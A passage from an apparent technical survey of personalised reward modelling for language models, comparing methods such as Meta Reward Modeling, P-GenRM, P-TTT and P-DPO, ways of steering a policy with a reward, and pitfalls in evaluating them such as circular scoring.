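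They also tried a shortcut for developers who already have a pooled reward model, which was to keep its internal features and refit only the final layer to each user. This did no better than the unchanged pooled model, apparently because training on merged judgements had not preserved the features on which users differ. To learn those features, developers need to record who made each judgement from the start, even if only as an anonymous ID.

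### Training a model to adapt

The weighted sum needs starting weights for each new user, and these matter a lot when there are only five or ten judgements. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt to a user from that few. During training, the developer repeatedly shows the model some of one user's judgements and tests how well it predicts the rest.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), from 2023, uses a few of a user's judged examples to predict further preferences. It does so with an extra transformer module, the type of network that language models use. The module takes numerical summaries of the examples as input. GPO was designed for groups but works equally well for individuals. All users share the module, and a new user only has to supply examples, with no further training.

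*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-learning with the weighted sum in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. The method learns the base scores and a shared set of starting weights, w₀. For each user in training, it takes one gradient step from w₀ on a tenth of the user's judgements, measures the error on the other nine tenths, and adjusts w₀ and the base scores to reduce that error. It gives extra weight to the half of users whose choices are hardest to predict, so that training doesn't only improve results for users who were already easy to predict. For a new user, the method starts at w₀ and takes the same kind of step on their judgements.

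The model uses only two base scores, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Only the ratio and signs of the two weights affect which of two responses it predicts a user will prefer, so almost all it stores about a person's taste is the balance between two rewards. Without meta-learning, accuracy for new users on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled reward's 64.2%. Without a sensible starting point, fitting even two weights to a few judgements can therefore give less accurate predictions than the pooled reward.

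### Personas, rubrics and evaluation chains

The methods so far store a user's taste as numbers, but a language model can also describe it in text. In SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, a language model proposes reasons for a user's past choices, turns them into a short persona, and picks the most informative past examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a reward model, or of a language model that acts as judge. The developer stores about a page of text for each user, which the user could in principle read and correct.

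SynthesizeMe gives each person one persona, but people want different things on different occasions. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the reward model write a new analysis, called an evaluation chain, for every prompt. The model infers from three past choices what the user is likely to want in this situation, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. In one example, the user asks for music recommendations, and the model gives 30 points to helpfulness and specificity and 20 to factual accuracy. When the same person asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy and nuance get 25 points, and a new criterion, willingness to explore several viewpoints, gets 15.

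Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained P-GenRM to imitate evaluation chains from a stronger language model. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for scoring the user's chosen response higher and another for covering the user's stated preferences. Removing either reward lowered accuracy. In its most elaborate form, the model writes 16 analyses for the user, averages their scores, and adds the average score from 8 more analyses based on the choices of similar users.

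A reward model given text about a user may fail to pick up the user's preferences from it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with a user's past preference pairs in the prompt. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on past pairs, so that the history described someone with the opposite taste. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it sharply raised their accuracy on the training data, in one case from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

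Their own method, P-TTT (Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training), writes the choices into a small, temporary part of the model's weights. For each past pair, it makes the update

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction linked to high reward, and η is the step size. Responses that resemble the user's past choices then score higher, and those that resemble past rejections score lower. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the update, so the model can hardly ignore them. In the same test, 78% of its correct predictions changed. Adding a user takes a single pass through that person's history, with no conventional training.

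### What the comparisons found

Dong and colleagues compared the older methods on three datasets with thousands of judgements per user. Li and colleagues' embedding method had the highest reward accuracy on all three, with a lead of at most 6% over separate models, which came second. The others were much less accurate wherever users disagreed strongly, and retrieving past choices into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model came last, with accuracy close to guessing. However, separate models captured the tastes of the least conventional user in PersonalLLM, which the embedding method did only in part.

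The methods ranked differently when they had little data. Dong and colleagues gave them 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from new PersonalLLM users. GPO did best by a wide margin and came close to separate models trained on all the data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model.

But GPO did poorly on other tests. In Dong and colleagues' own experiments, it failed to learn the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS, however much data it had. When Wang and colleagues simulated a different set of PersonalLLM users and started from much smaller language models, GPO was right about half the time, no better than chance.

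The table below gives reward accuracy, in percent, from three recent comparisons. The PRISM and TL;DR figures come from Cai and colleagues and are for new users, who each supplied about half of their PRISM conversations or 50 TL;DR pairs. The filtered PRISM and Arena figures come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, and cover only the cases that Ryan and colleagues judged most worth personalising. The PersonalLLM figures come from Wang and colleagues, who used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each figure is best compared with the pooled figure in its column.

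| Method | PRISM | TL;DR | PRISM, filtered | Arena, filtered | PersonalLLM (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 64.2 | 67.8 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 48.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 50.3 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 56.7 | 57.3 | – |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | – | – | – |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 69.8 | – |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | – | – | 58.2 |
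| P-GenRM | – | – | 65.3 | 72.7 | – |
| P-TTT | – | – | – | – | 61.3 |

On the filtered data, GPO, VPL and PAL are 5 to 10 points worse than the pooled reward, but on unfiltered PRISM, GPO and VPL match it. Most of Cai and colleagues' methods started from the same pretrained reward model, so the large deficits elsewhere are probably due more to weaker starting points than to personalisation. Starting from the same model removes the deficit but doesn't produce a gain over the pooled reward.

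Cai and colleagues report that Meta Reward Modeling beats the best rival by 1.1% to 2.1% in relative terms, using a version built on a newer pretrained reward model than most of its rivals used. The table shows the version with the same starting point, which beats the best rival by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points across all their tests. This version scores 0.7 points higher than the pooled reward on PRISM and 1.2 points higher on TL;DR.

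The same method gains much more on simulated users. It beats the pooled reward by 9 points on PersonalLLM and by nearly 20 on another simulated population, whose users value different qualities in a response. The method can evidently learn tastes when they are strong and consistent. Its small gains on real judgements suggest that people's choices in these datasets reflect much less personal taste that a model could learn from so few examples.

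P-GenRM has the largest gains on real choices, beating the pooled reward by 2 points on filtered PRISM and 5.5 on filtered Arena. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over the previous best methods, and averaging many analyses adds about 3 points more. The Arena result is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 2 points on a test set of only 131 users. Filtering also makes both datasets more favourable to personalisation. However, there is good evidence that the user's own history matters. When the researchers replaced it with the histories of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, both below the pooled reward.

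Other methods do less well on this kind of test. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gave each user another person's fitted parameters or past examples, and the quality of the selected responses hardly changed for any of the trained methods it compared. Any developer can run the same test with little extra work, and if swapping users makes no difference, the model isn't personalised, however accurate it is.

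Average accuracy can also hide users for whom a method fails. For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only about 38% of the time, and the rival methods did worse. These low scores are partly due to chance, because each user had few test pairs and the group was selected for its low scores. Even so, predictions for some of these users are probably worse than random guessing.

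### Choosing a method for 10, 100 or 1,000 judgements

A builder can't find the best method for each user by testing methods on that user's judgements alone. If a method is about 65% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from ten held-out judgements has a standard error of 15 percentage points. With a hundred judgements the standard error is still 5 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods on real choices. The builder therefore has to choose a method using averages over many users, with the pooled reward as the starting point for everyone.

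About 10 judgements per user are enough to adjust only a few weights, especially as some of them will go against the user's usual taste. A weighted sum with meta-learned starting weights takes little compute and is unlikely to do much harm, and PReF chooses questions so that each answer is more informative. If the builder has enough compute to have a language model write an analysis of every response, P-GenRM has better results. Its accuracy on Arena was 60% with one past choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth did not improve it.

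Asking people what they want may be simpler. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 predict users' choices. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the user, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2% when it read the user's own description of how an AI should respond. One or two sentences from the user improved accuracy about as much as the inferred persona, and combining these and other stated preferences gave 66.2%.

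About 100 judgements would be enough to fit a weighted sum of about six base scores, or a meta-learned module such as GPO if a pilot shows that it works on the builder's own users. More flexible models are risky with so few judgements. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models that combine several specialised networks became less accurate after adapting to 50 examples from a simulated user. The builder should hold back some of each user's judgements to test whether personal rewards beat the pooled one on average. If they don't, the builder should limit how far the weights can move.

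A separate model for each user becomes realistic with 1,000 judgements, but few ordinary users will ever supply that many. Li and colleagues' embedding method is the better default because it stores far less and was more accurate on average in Dong and colleagues' tests. A separate model is worthwhile mainly for someone whose taste is so unusual that training on other people's judgements would make predictions of that person's preferences less accurate.

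## Using the personal reward to change the responses

A fitted reward model only scores responses. To change them, a developer has to use the scores to steer the policy. Best-of-N and reward-guided decoding do this when the policy generates a response, without changing its weights. Reinforcement learning and a personalised form of DPO (P-DPO) change the weights beforehand. All four methods balance pleasing the user against staying close to the original policy.

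### The target

Write π₀ for the original policy and π for the steered one. The developer wants the π that maximises

average of r(x, y, u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over the responses y that π writes to prompt x for user u, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

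This problem has an exact solution, which the earlier example of short and long answers used:

π(y | x, u) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y, u) / β ) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the policy has only three possible responses to a prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward for this user | 0 | 1 | 2 |
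| New probability, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| New probability, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, 2.15, gives the third row. Halving β to 0.5 squares the multipliers, which makes C, originally the least likely response, the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with β at 1, and to 1.59 with β at 0.5.

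A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates C, whose true reward for this user is 0. The original policy then has an average true reward of 0.30. Steering with β at 1 still raises this to 0.38, because B also becomes more likely. Steering with β at 0.5 lowers it to 0.27, so the user is worse off than with no steering, even though the average score from the reward model is much higher. In general, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds relative to the other responses by 2.7 when β is 1, by 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

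Personal rewards are especially prone to this problem because developers fit them to so few judgements. One remedy is to rely less on the personal part of the reward when there is little evidence about the user. The reward model in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this. It summarises a user's choices in a latent variable, which affects the score less when its signal is weaker.

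In practice, nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. The steering methods approximate the target in different ways without computing Z.

### Best-of-N

Showing the user the highest-scoring of N responses requires no training beyond the reward model and works with almost any policy.

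Best-of-N can only choose from the N responses the policy writes. If 10% of the policy's responses are of the type a user likes, the chance of getting at least one in N responses is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 0.34 for 4 responses and 0.81 for 16. For a type that makes up only 1% of responses, the chance is 0.15 with 16 responses and 0.47 with 64. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the policy alone.

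Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. In the three-response example, best-of-4 shows the user C with probability 0.34, the same as steering with β at 1, and best-of-10 shows it with probability 0.65, close to the result with β at 0.5. A large N therefore carries the same risk as a small β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that more samples make it easier to find a response that the reward model overrates. Further increases in N also help less as N grows, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats as a trade-off between reward and computation. Going from 4 samples to 8 raises the chance of finding the type of response that appears in 10% of samples from 34% to 57%, while going from 32 to 64 raises it only from 97% to nearly 100%.

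A developer can improve the chosen response by making suitable candidates more common. Zhang and He, for example, retrieved samples of the user's past writing and added them to the prompt before the policy generated its candidates, so the reward model chose among responses that were already personalised. Any gain over the unmodified policy with this method combines the effects of the prompt and the reward, so a fair test of the reward has to keep the prompt the same.

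### Reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward at every token, so the policy has to write only one response. At each step, the policy lists its most likely next tokens, often the top ten. The reward model scores the response so far with each of these tokens added. The software then combines the two models' scores:

score(v) = log π₀(v | x, y_<t) + r(x, y_<t + v, u) / β,

where y_<t is the response so far and v is a possible next token. It picks the token with the highest score, or samples one in proportion to exp(score), and moves on to the next step. Many papers multiply the reward by a constant instead of dividing it by β, so in those papers a larger constant means stronger steering.

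Suppose a user dislikes preambles. The policy gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that starts a preamble and 0.3 to one that starts a direct answer, and the reward model scores these openings 0 and 1. With β at 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.82, so the software picks the direct opening. Best-of-N could return a direct answer only if one of its samples happened to be direct.

The difficulty is that the reward model has to score unfinished responses. A user who likes answers that end with an example will give high ratings to finished responses that do, but no response has reached its closing example after ten tokens. If a user likes short answers, every response is short at the start, including those that will end up long.

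*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that the problem is general. Ordinary training compares only finished responses, so a reward model's scores for fragments could be anything. In the extreme case, the model might score every fragment 0 and give the correct reward only when the last token arrives. It would then rank finished responses perfectly but influence only the choice of the last token.

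As a remedy, they also proposed training the reward model on fragments of responses. If a user preferred response A to response B, the first ten tokens of A count as preferred to the first ten of B, and likewise for every other length. Many of these labels mean little, because two responses may start almost identically. But with enough data, a fragment's score reflects how likely it is to become a response that the user prefers. In tests with pooled rewards, this worked better than earlier guided decoding and about as well as fine-tuning the policy.

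Even this remedy doesn't match the target exactly. An exact match would require each fragment's score to account for every possible continuation, which is as hard to compute as Z. Rashid and colleagues show that their method corresponds to a ratio of two fine-tuned policies, one for fragments of each length, rather than to any single fine-tuned policy.

**PAD.** An early personalised version came from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, short for Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time. PAD gets a reward for each token by comparing two copies of a language model, one trained on preferences and one not. If the trained copy gives a token a higher probability than the untrained copy does, the token's reward is positive. A set of weights, w, adapts this reward to the user's preferences:

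score(v) = log π₀(v) + b · w · [ log π_trained(v) − log π_untrained(v) ].

The constant b acts as 1/β, and Chen and colleagues set it to 1. When they raised it too high, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness began to fall. They attribute this to the responses moving too far from the original policy's knowledge.

For PAD, Chen and colleagues put descriptions of preferences, such as "expert and comprehensive", in the prompt, and the model calculated w from these rather than from individual people's choices. A developer could instead use weights fitted to a user's judgements, but the paper's experiments don't test how well that would work.

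The experiments show that guided decoding can change responses more than best-of-N can. A separate model rated the humour of the original policy's responses at −0.92 on average. Guided decoding raised this to 0.82, while picking the best of ten responses raised it only to −0.78, presumably because the original policy seldom wrote anything funny. Ordinary generation took 120 seconds, guided decoding took 256 and picking the best of ten took 1,250. Guided decoding doubled the memory needed, from about 17 to 34 gigabytes.

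*CARD* (2026) cuts the computation needed for guidance by using the policy's internal state, the numbers it computes before choosing each token. A small shared module reduces this state to a few dimensions of style, multiplies each dimension by a number for how much the user likes it, and uses the result to adjust the token probabilities. The developer needs to store only one number per dimension for each user.

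### Factorised ranking

*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, from September 2026, uses the policy's internal states for both best-of-N and guided decoding. To find out how much a perfect selector could gain, the researchers first had a 7-billion-parameter model write 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets. They compared these with a reference text for the user, usually one the user had written, using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

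Picking the response that overlapped most with the reference kept improving results as the number of candidates grew to 64. Four general-purpose reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, captured at most 23% of this possible gain, even though they were given the user's profile. On long answers, they did no better than picking at random. However, part of this gain is unattainable, because some of the 64 responses will share more words with the reference by chance, and no selector could identify those without seeing the reference.

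The researchers' own selector is a small network with 2.8 million parameters. It combines three lists of numbers from the policy's last layer, which represent the prompt, the user's profile and the candidate response, into a score. They trained it to predict each candidate's overlap with the reference. It outperformed the general-purpose reward models on all nine datasets, although an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did even better.

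Its main advantage is speed. For 64 short responses on one graphics processor, writing the candidates took 0.65 seconds and scoring them with a large reward model took 2.4 seconds on average. The small network scored them in about 0.0001 seconds. The researchers' software had to compute the internal states again in a separate pass, which added 0.13 seconds, but scoring was still about 18 times faster than with the large reward model, partly because the software for the large models was slower. For long answers, writing the candidates took about 11 seconds, so a faster selector would reduce the wait only slightly.

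In the guided version, the policy generates a single response, and the ranker is used only when the policy's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The software calculates which change to the internal state would raise the ranker's score fastest and makes tokens that fit this change more likely. At the default setting, the ranker was used for 4% to 39% of tokens, depending on the dataset. The results were about as good as best-of-2 to best-of-4 on short texts and long answers, and slightly worse than that on explanations of recommendations.

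Much of this apparent gain may come from avoiding random sampling rather than from the ranker. The guided policy always took the highest-scoring token, whereas the best-of-N candidates came from random sampling. Cutting the strength of the ranker's adjustments to a fifth of the default hardly changed the results.

The selection may also not be very personal. As noted earlier, swapping users at this stage hardly changed the results. The researchers attribute this to the user's profile already being in the policy's prompt when it generated the candidates. If so, the personalisation comes from the prompt, and the ranker mostly picks responses that are good matches in general.

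### Reinforcement learning for each user

Reinforcement learning builds the reward into the policy's weights. The developer starts with a copy of the policy and has it write responses to many prompts. The user's reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the penalty from each score:

r(x, y, u) − β · [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ].

An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the weights to make responses that did better than expected more likely. The new policy generates another batch, and the cycle repeats many times.

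After training, the policy responds as quickly as any other model of its size. It can also learn to write responses that were once extremely rare, because each round of training builds on the responses that the previous round made more common. But such a thorough search for high rewards will also find the reward model's mistakes, and only the penalty limits how far the policy exploits them.

The computation needed for reinforcement learning is hard to justify for one user. Each run needs a policy that writes new responses throughout training, a reward model, and a copy of the original policy for calculating the penalty. The developer must repeat the training for every user, and again whenever a user's reward changes much. Even at one hour per user on one processor, training for a million users would take 114 processor-years. Rezk and colleagues consider this approach infeasible at scale,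 partly because reinforcement learning is often unstable and someone would have to deal with the failures.

Storing a policy for each user is a smaller problem. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter policy takes 16 gigabytes, but the developer can instead train an adapter for each user, which is a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. An adapter with 21 million parameters takes 42 megabytes, so adapters for a million users take 42 terabytes. The system then has to load the right adapter whenever a user sends a message.

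Some methods reduce the number of training runs by training one policy for each quality rather than one for each person. In Personalized Soups and Rewarded Soups, two methods that Chen and colleagues compared with PAD, the developer trains separate policies for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, then averages their weights in the proportions a user wants. Three qualities need three training runs, however many users there are. But the developer has to choose the qualities beforehand, and averaging the weights may not produce the best policy for rewards mixed in the same proportions.

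### P-DPO

P-DPO trains one policy for everyone and has no separate reward model. Li and colleagues developed it from DPO, whose implicit reward is β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] plus β · log Z. Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly until its implicit rewards match people's choices.

P-DPO adds the user to this. Write

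m(u) = β · log[ π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x) ] − β · log[ π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x) ],

where A is the response that the user preferred and B is the other one. This is the lead in reward that the policy implicitly gives A for user u. Training uses the same mixed loss as the embedding method for reward models, with σ( m(u) ) as the predicted probability that user u prefers A:

loss = −α · log σ( m(u) ) − (1 − α) · log σ( m(u₀) ),

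where α and the generic user u₀ have the same roles as before.

For example, the policy predicts a 73% probability that a user prefers A when m is 1. If β is 0.1, the probability of A relative to B has to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, to reach that value. If both responses are 100 tokens long, raising the probability of each token in A by about 5% and lowering that of each token in B by about 5% is enough.

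The user embedding in P-DPO is a few learned tokens, usually ten. P-DPO puts them before the prompt and trains them together with the policy's weights. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, ten tokens take up about 82 kilobytes. Li and colleagues also tried building each user's tokens as a weighted combination of 10 or 100 shared sets, so each user needed only 10 or 100 weights. Kirk and colleagues used this version in their PRISM-X experiment. The personalised prompts they compared it with used 38 times as many tokens when generating responses.

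P-DPO can change responses a great deal, as one of Li and colleagues' simulations shows. They took ten annotators from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the policy wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, though the training data contained no empty summaries.

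Li and colleagues count this as a success, since an empty summary is the shortest possible and so has the highest reward for a user who always prefers the shorter one. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The choices in the data didn't show where the preference for brevity would stop, and the policy extrapolated far beyond them. Best-of-N would have been safer, because it could have returned an empty response only if the original policy had written one.

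### Comparing delay, cost, storage and reach

The figures below assume a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| | Extra delay | Training needed | Storage per user | How far responses can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The policy must finish N responses before the user sees one | A reward model | A few numbers to a page of text for most reward models | Only to responses the policy already writes fairly often |
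| Reward-guided decoding | About double the usual time in PAD | A reward model that can score fragments | Same as best-of-N | To unusual responses made of fairly likely tokens |
| Reinforcement learning per user | None from the policy itself | A reward model and one run per user | 42 megabytes (adapter) to 16 gigabytes (full copy) | Very far |
| P-DPO | Almost none | One run for all users | About 82 kilobytes, or 10 to 100 weights | Very far |

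Rezk and colleagues rule out best-of-N for personalised writing because of its delay. This objection seems right for long answers, especially in a chatbot that normally shows its text as it writes, but it is less convincing for headlines or short replies, where a system can write dozens of candidates in under a second. A developer with enough processors can also generate the candidates in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

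The methods that change the weights need little compute to run but are harder to update. With best-of-N, a new user can benefit as soon as the reward model has learned something about their taste. P-DPO has to fit new tokens for that person and gives generic responses until then. P-DPO is also harder to move to a new policy, because its tokens work only with the weights they were trained with. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, used the same PAD reward model to steer four different policies without retraining it.

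The best choice therefore depends on how much the developer trusts the reward. With only ten judgements from each user, a small N or a large β limits the damage from errors in the reward by allowing only slight changes to the responses, and the evidence may not justify larger ones. P-DPO makes more sense when many users have already supplied judgements and the developer can test the trained policy before releasing it.

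Companies that offer personalised assistants mostly take the simpler approach of giving the model information about the user as text. The memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude described earlier work this way. These features don't show whether any of the products also uses a separate reward for each user. Using text also lets a company give the same profile to its next model without training anything again.

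## Testing whether a more accurate reward produces better responses

After steering the policy with a personal reward, a developer needs to check whether the responses improved. Asking users is slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on automatic measures. The four common ones are reward accuracy, policy accuracy, similarity to what the user wrote, and the score from a judge model given the user's criteria. They are listed roughly in order of how closely they measure the response that the user will see, starting with the least direct, and all of them can miss a failure.

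### Four automatic measures

Reward accuracy is the easiest measure to compute. The developer holds back some of a user's preference pairs and counts how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. This tests the reward model alone, usually on responses that other language models wrote. It also ignores the size of the scores. A reward model that badly overrates one unusual kind of response may rank only a few pairs wrongly, but steering makes that kind of response more likely.

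Policy accuracy, which Rezk and colleagues introduced for personal rewards, uses the same held-back pairs but ranks them with the scores that steer generation. For reward-guided decoding, the score of a response is a sum over its tokens:

s(y) = Σ_t [ log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ · r(x, y_≤t, u) ],

where y_≤t is the response up to token t and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a user prefers A to B, and both are 20 tokens long. The reward model gives the finished responses 1.0 and 0.2, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But averaged over all 20 lengths, its scores are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, and the policy's log-probabilities are −30 and −28. With λ at 1, A's total is −30 + 6 = −24 and B's is −28 + 8 = −20, so the steered policy gets the pair wrong.

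A policy can also rank two responses correctly and then write one the user likes less than either, because policy accuracy measures only how the policy ranks existing responses.

Measuring similarity avoids this by comparing what the steered policy writes with a text that the user wrote for the same task. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two texts share, ROUGE-L also takes account of their order, and BERTScore gives some credit for similar meanings. Word counts can mislead. If a researcher's title is "Fast Graph Search with Few Labels", the sensible alternative "Quick Lookup in Sparsely Labelled Networks" has a ROUGE-1 of 0, while the scrambled "Few Labels Search with Fast Graph" has a perfect 100. Similarity is also a poor measure for many chatbot tasks, such as explaining a diagnosis, where the user doesn't want the explanation they would have written themselves.

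To use a judge model, the developer gives a language model the response and a list of what the user wants, and it returns a score. It can give a good response a high score even when the wording is unfamiliar. But the score can't be more accurate than the list. If the list doesn't mention that the user hates bullet points, a response full of them won't get a lower score. Judge models also favour certain kinds of response, which may not be the kinds the user prefers.

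### Do the measures agree?

Rezk and colleagues calculated the first three measures for the same set of methods, using three datasets.

| | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries of Reddit posts | Open conversation | Titles for research papers |
| Users in the main training | 10, with about 2,100 pairs each | 1,232, with about 22 each | 485, with about 49 each |
| New users | 31, with 100 pairs each | 139, with about 15 each | 126, with about 49 each |
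| Size of reward model | 135 million parameters | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Sizes of policy | 135 million to 1.7 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |

The personal methods were PReF, PAL, VPL, P-DPO, two versions of LoRe, and two simple baselines, MPU and MPU-Avg, that give each user a small network. The pooled methods were GenARM, which learns a reward for each token, and two ordinary reward models, one that scores a response from its last token and one that averages over all its tokens. All the methods except P-DPO and PAL steered by reward-guided decoding, which PAL doesn't support. The team compared them with the unsteered policy and with a policy that had eight of the user's past choices in its prompt.

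Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how reward accuracy and policy accuracy rank the methods. It is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. On TL;DR, τ was 0.31 with the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. A τ of 0.08 means that the measures agree on 54% of pairs, so a developer who picked the more accurate of two reward models would get the more accurate policy only slightly more often than by chance.

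LoRe was the only reward, personal or pooled, that beat the unsteered policy. Its reward accuracy on TL;DR was 83%, and its policy accuracy was 81% with all three policies, compared with 62–65% for the policies without steering. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy also depends on LoRe. With the largest policy, in 16 of the 21 possible pairs among the other seven rewards, the reward with the higher average reward accuracy had the lower average policy accuracy.

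Some of the other rewards' deficit may come from how Rezk and colleagues defined the scores. They averaged log-probabilities over tokens for the unsteered policy but summed them for the steered policies, and a sum favours short responses. LoRe's success may also not extend to more complex preferences, because the TL;DR users had one of two opposite stylistic preferences, which a weighted sum of two base scores can represent easily. On PRISM, LoRe's policy accuracy was about 57%, while the better pooled reward reached 64.5%.

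For PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29, but these figures are very noisy. Measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of computation, so the team used only one held-back pair from each of the 139 new users. An accuracy of 60% on 139 pairs has a standard error of about 4 points, and the policy accuracies ranged only from 56% to 66%. Noise of that size would push the correlation towards zero even if the two measures were closely related. VPL had the highest policy accuracy with the two smaller policies and the pooled reward did with the two larger ones, but they never differed by more than about three pairs.

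### Titles that users wrote

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to compare generated text with the user's own. Each user is a researcher. The preferred response is the title the researcher gave a paper, and the rejected one is the title of a different paper with a similar abstract. The team had first used a language model to write the rejected titles, but simple classifiers could identify these by their style without learning anything about preferences.

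The table gives average ROUGE-1 for the generated titles.

| Policy size | Unsteered | Pooled reward | LoRe | Random examples in the prompt | Retrieved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

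With the 7-billion-parameter policy, either reward adds half a point, while retrieved examples add 3.4 points. With the smallest policy, examples add nothing and the rewards add about one point.

None of the ranking measures predicted these results. Both reward accuracy and policy accuracy had a slightly negative Kendall's τ with ROUGE-1 at every policy size. With the largest policy, the pooled reward that averages over tokens had the highest policy accuracy, at 78%, but the titles generated with it scored only 38.9 on ROUGE-1, far below those from the unsteered policy.

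The identical columns for the pooled reward and LoRe suggest that the rewards had hardly any influence on the titles. LoRe's reward accuracy on this dataset was 66% and the pooled reward's was 85%, but their ROUGE-1 scores never differ by more than 0.03. Rezk and colleagues set the strength of steering separately for each reward, using a combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, and this procedure would tend to reduce the influence of an unreliable reward. The small gain over the unsteered policy may then come from some other difference between guided and ordinary decoding.

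If so, the experiment shows that developers can't count on these rewards to steer a policy usefully, but it doesn't test what would happen if an accurate reward strongly influenced the text.

### Circular scoring

GenARM rated nearly all of its own steered titles as improvements, and other reward models also benefited from circular scoring, where the same model steers the responses and grades them. In Rezk and colleagues' test, the pooled reward model that scores from the last token rated its steered titles above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although steering raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point. The one that averages over tokens did so 84% of the time with the largest policy, even though its titles were much less like the real ones. LoRe's figure was about 74%.

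Selection alone can produce such numbers. If a reward model scores responses at random, best-of-16 still shows the user the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The developer then compares its score with that of a fresh response from the unsteered policy. The chosen response wins unless the fresh one has the highest score of all 17, so it wins 16 times out of 17, or 94%, even though the user would prefer it only half the time. With 64 candidates, the circular win rate would be 98%.

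Real reward models aren't random, but steering with one still favours the responses it overrates. If the same model then judges the results, the test counts each of these mistakes as an improvement. Only a low result from such a circular test is informative. For example, VPL's reward model scored its steered titles above the alternatives about half the time, so steering had failed even to raise the model's own score.

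Grading responses with a second reward model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same judgements may well overrate the same responses. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses one language model to rate answers for the system and another to simulate the users who choose between them. The researchers then swapped the models' roles. Across 378,000 comparisons for 1,050 simulated students, choices based on the two models matched 64–68% of the time. Part of the mismatch is random, because the test draws each choice from a model's probabilities, but which model is used as the judge could still affect the result substantially.

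### How far the findings reach

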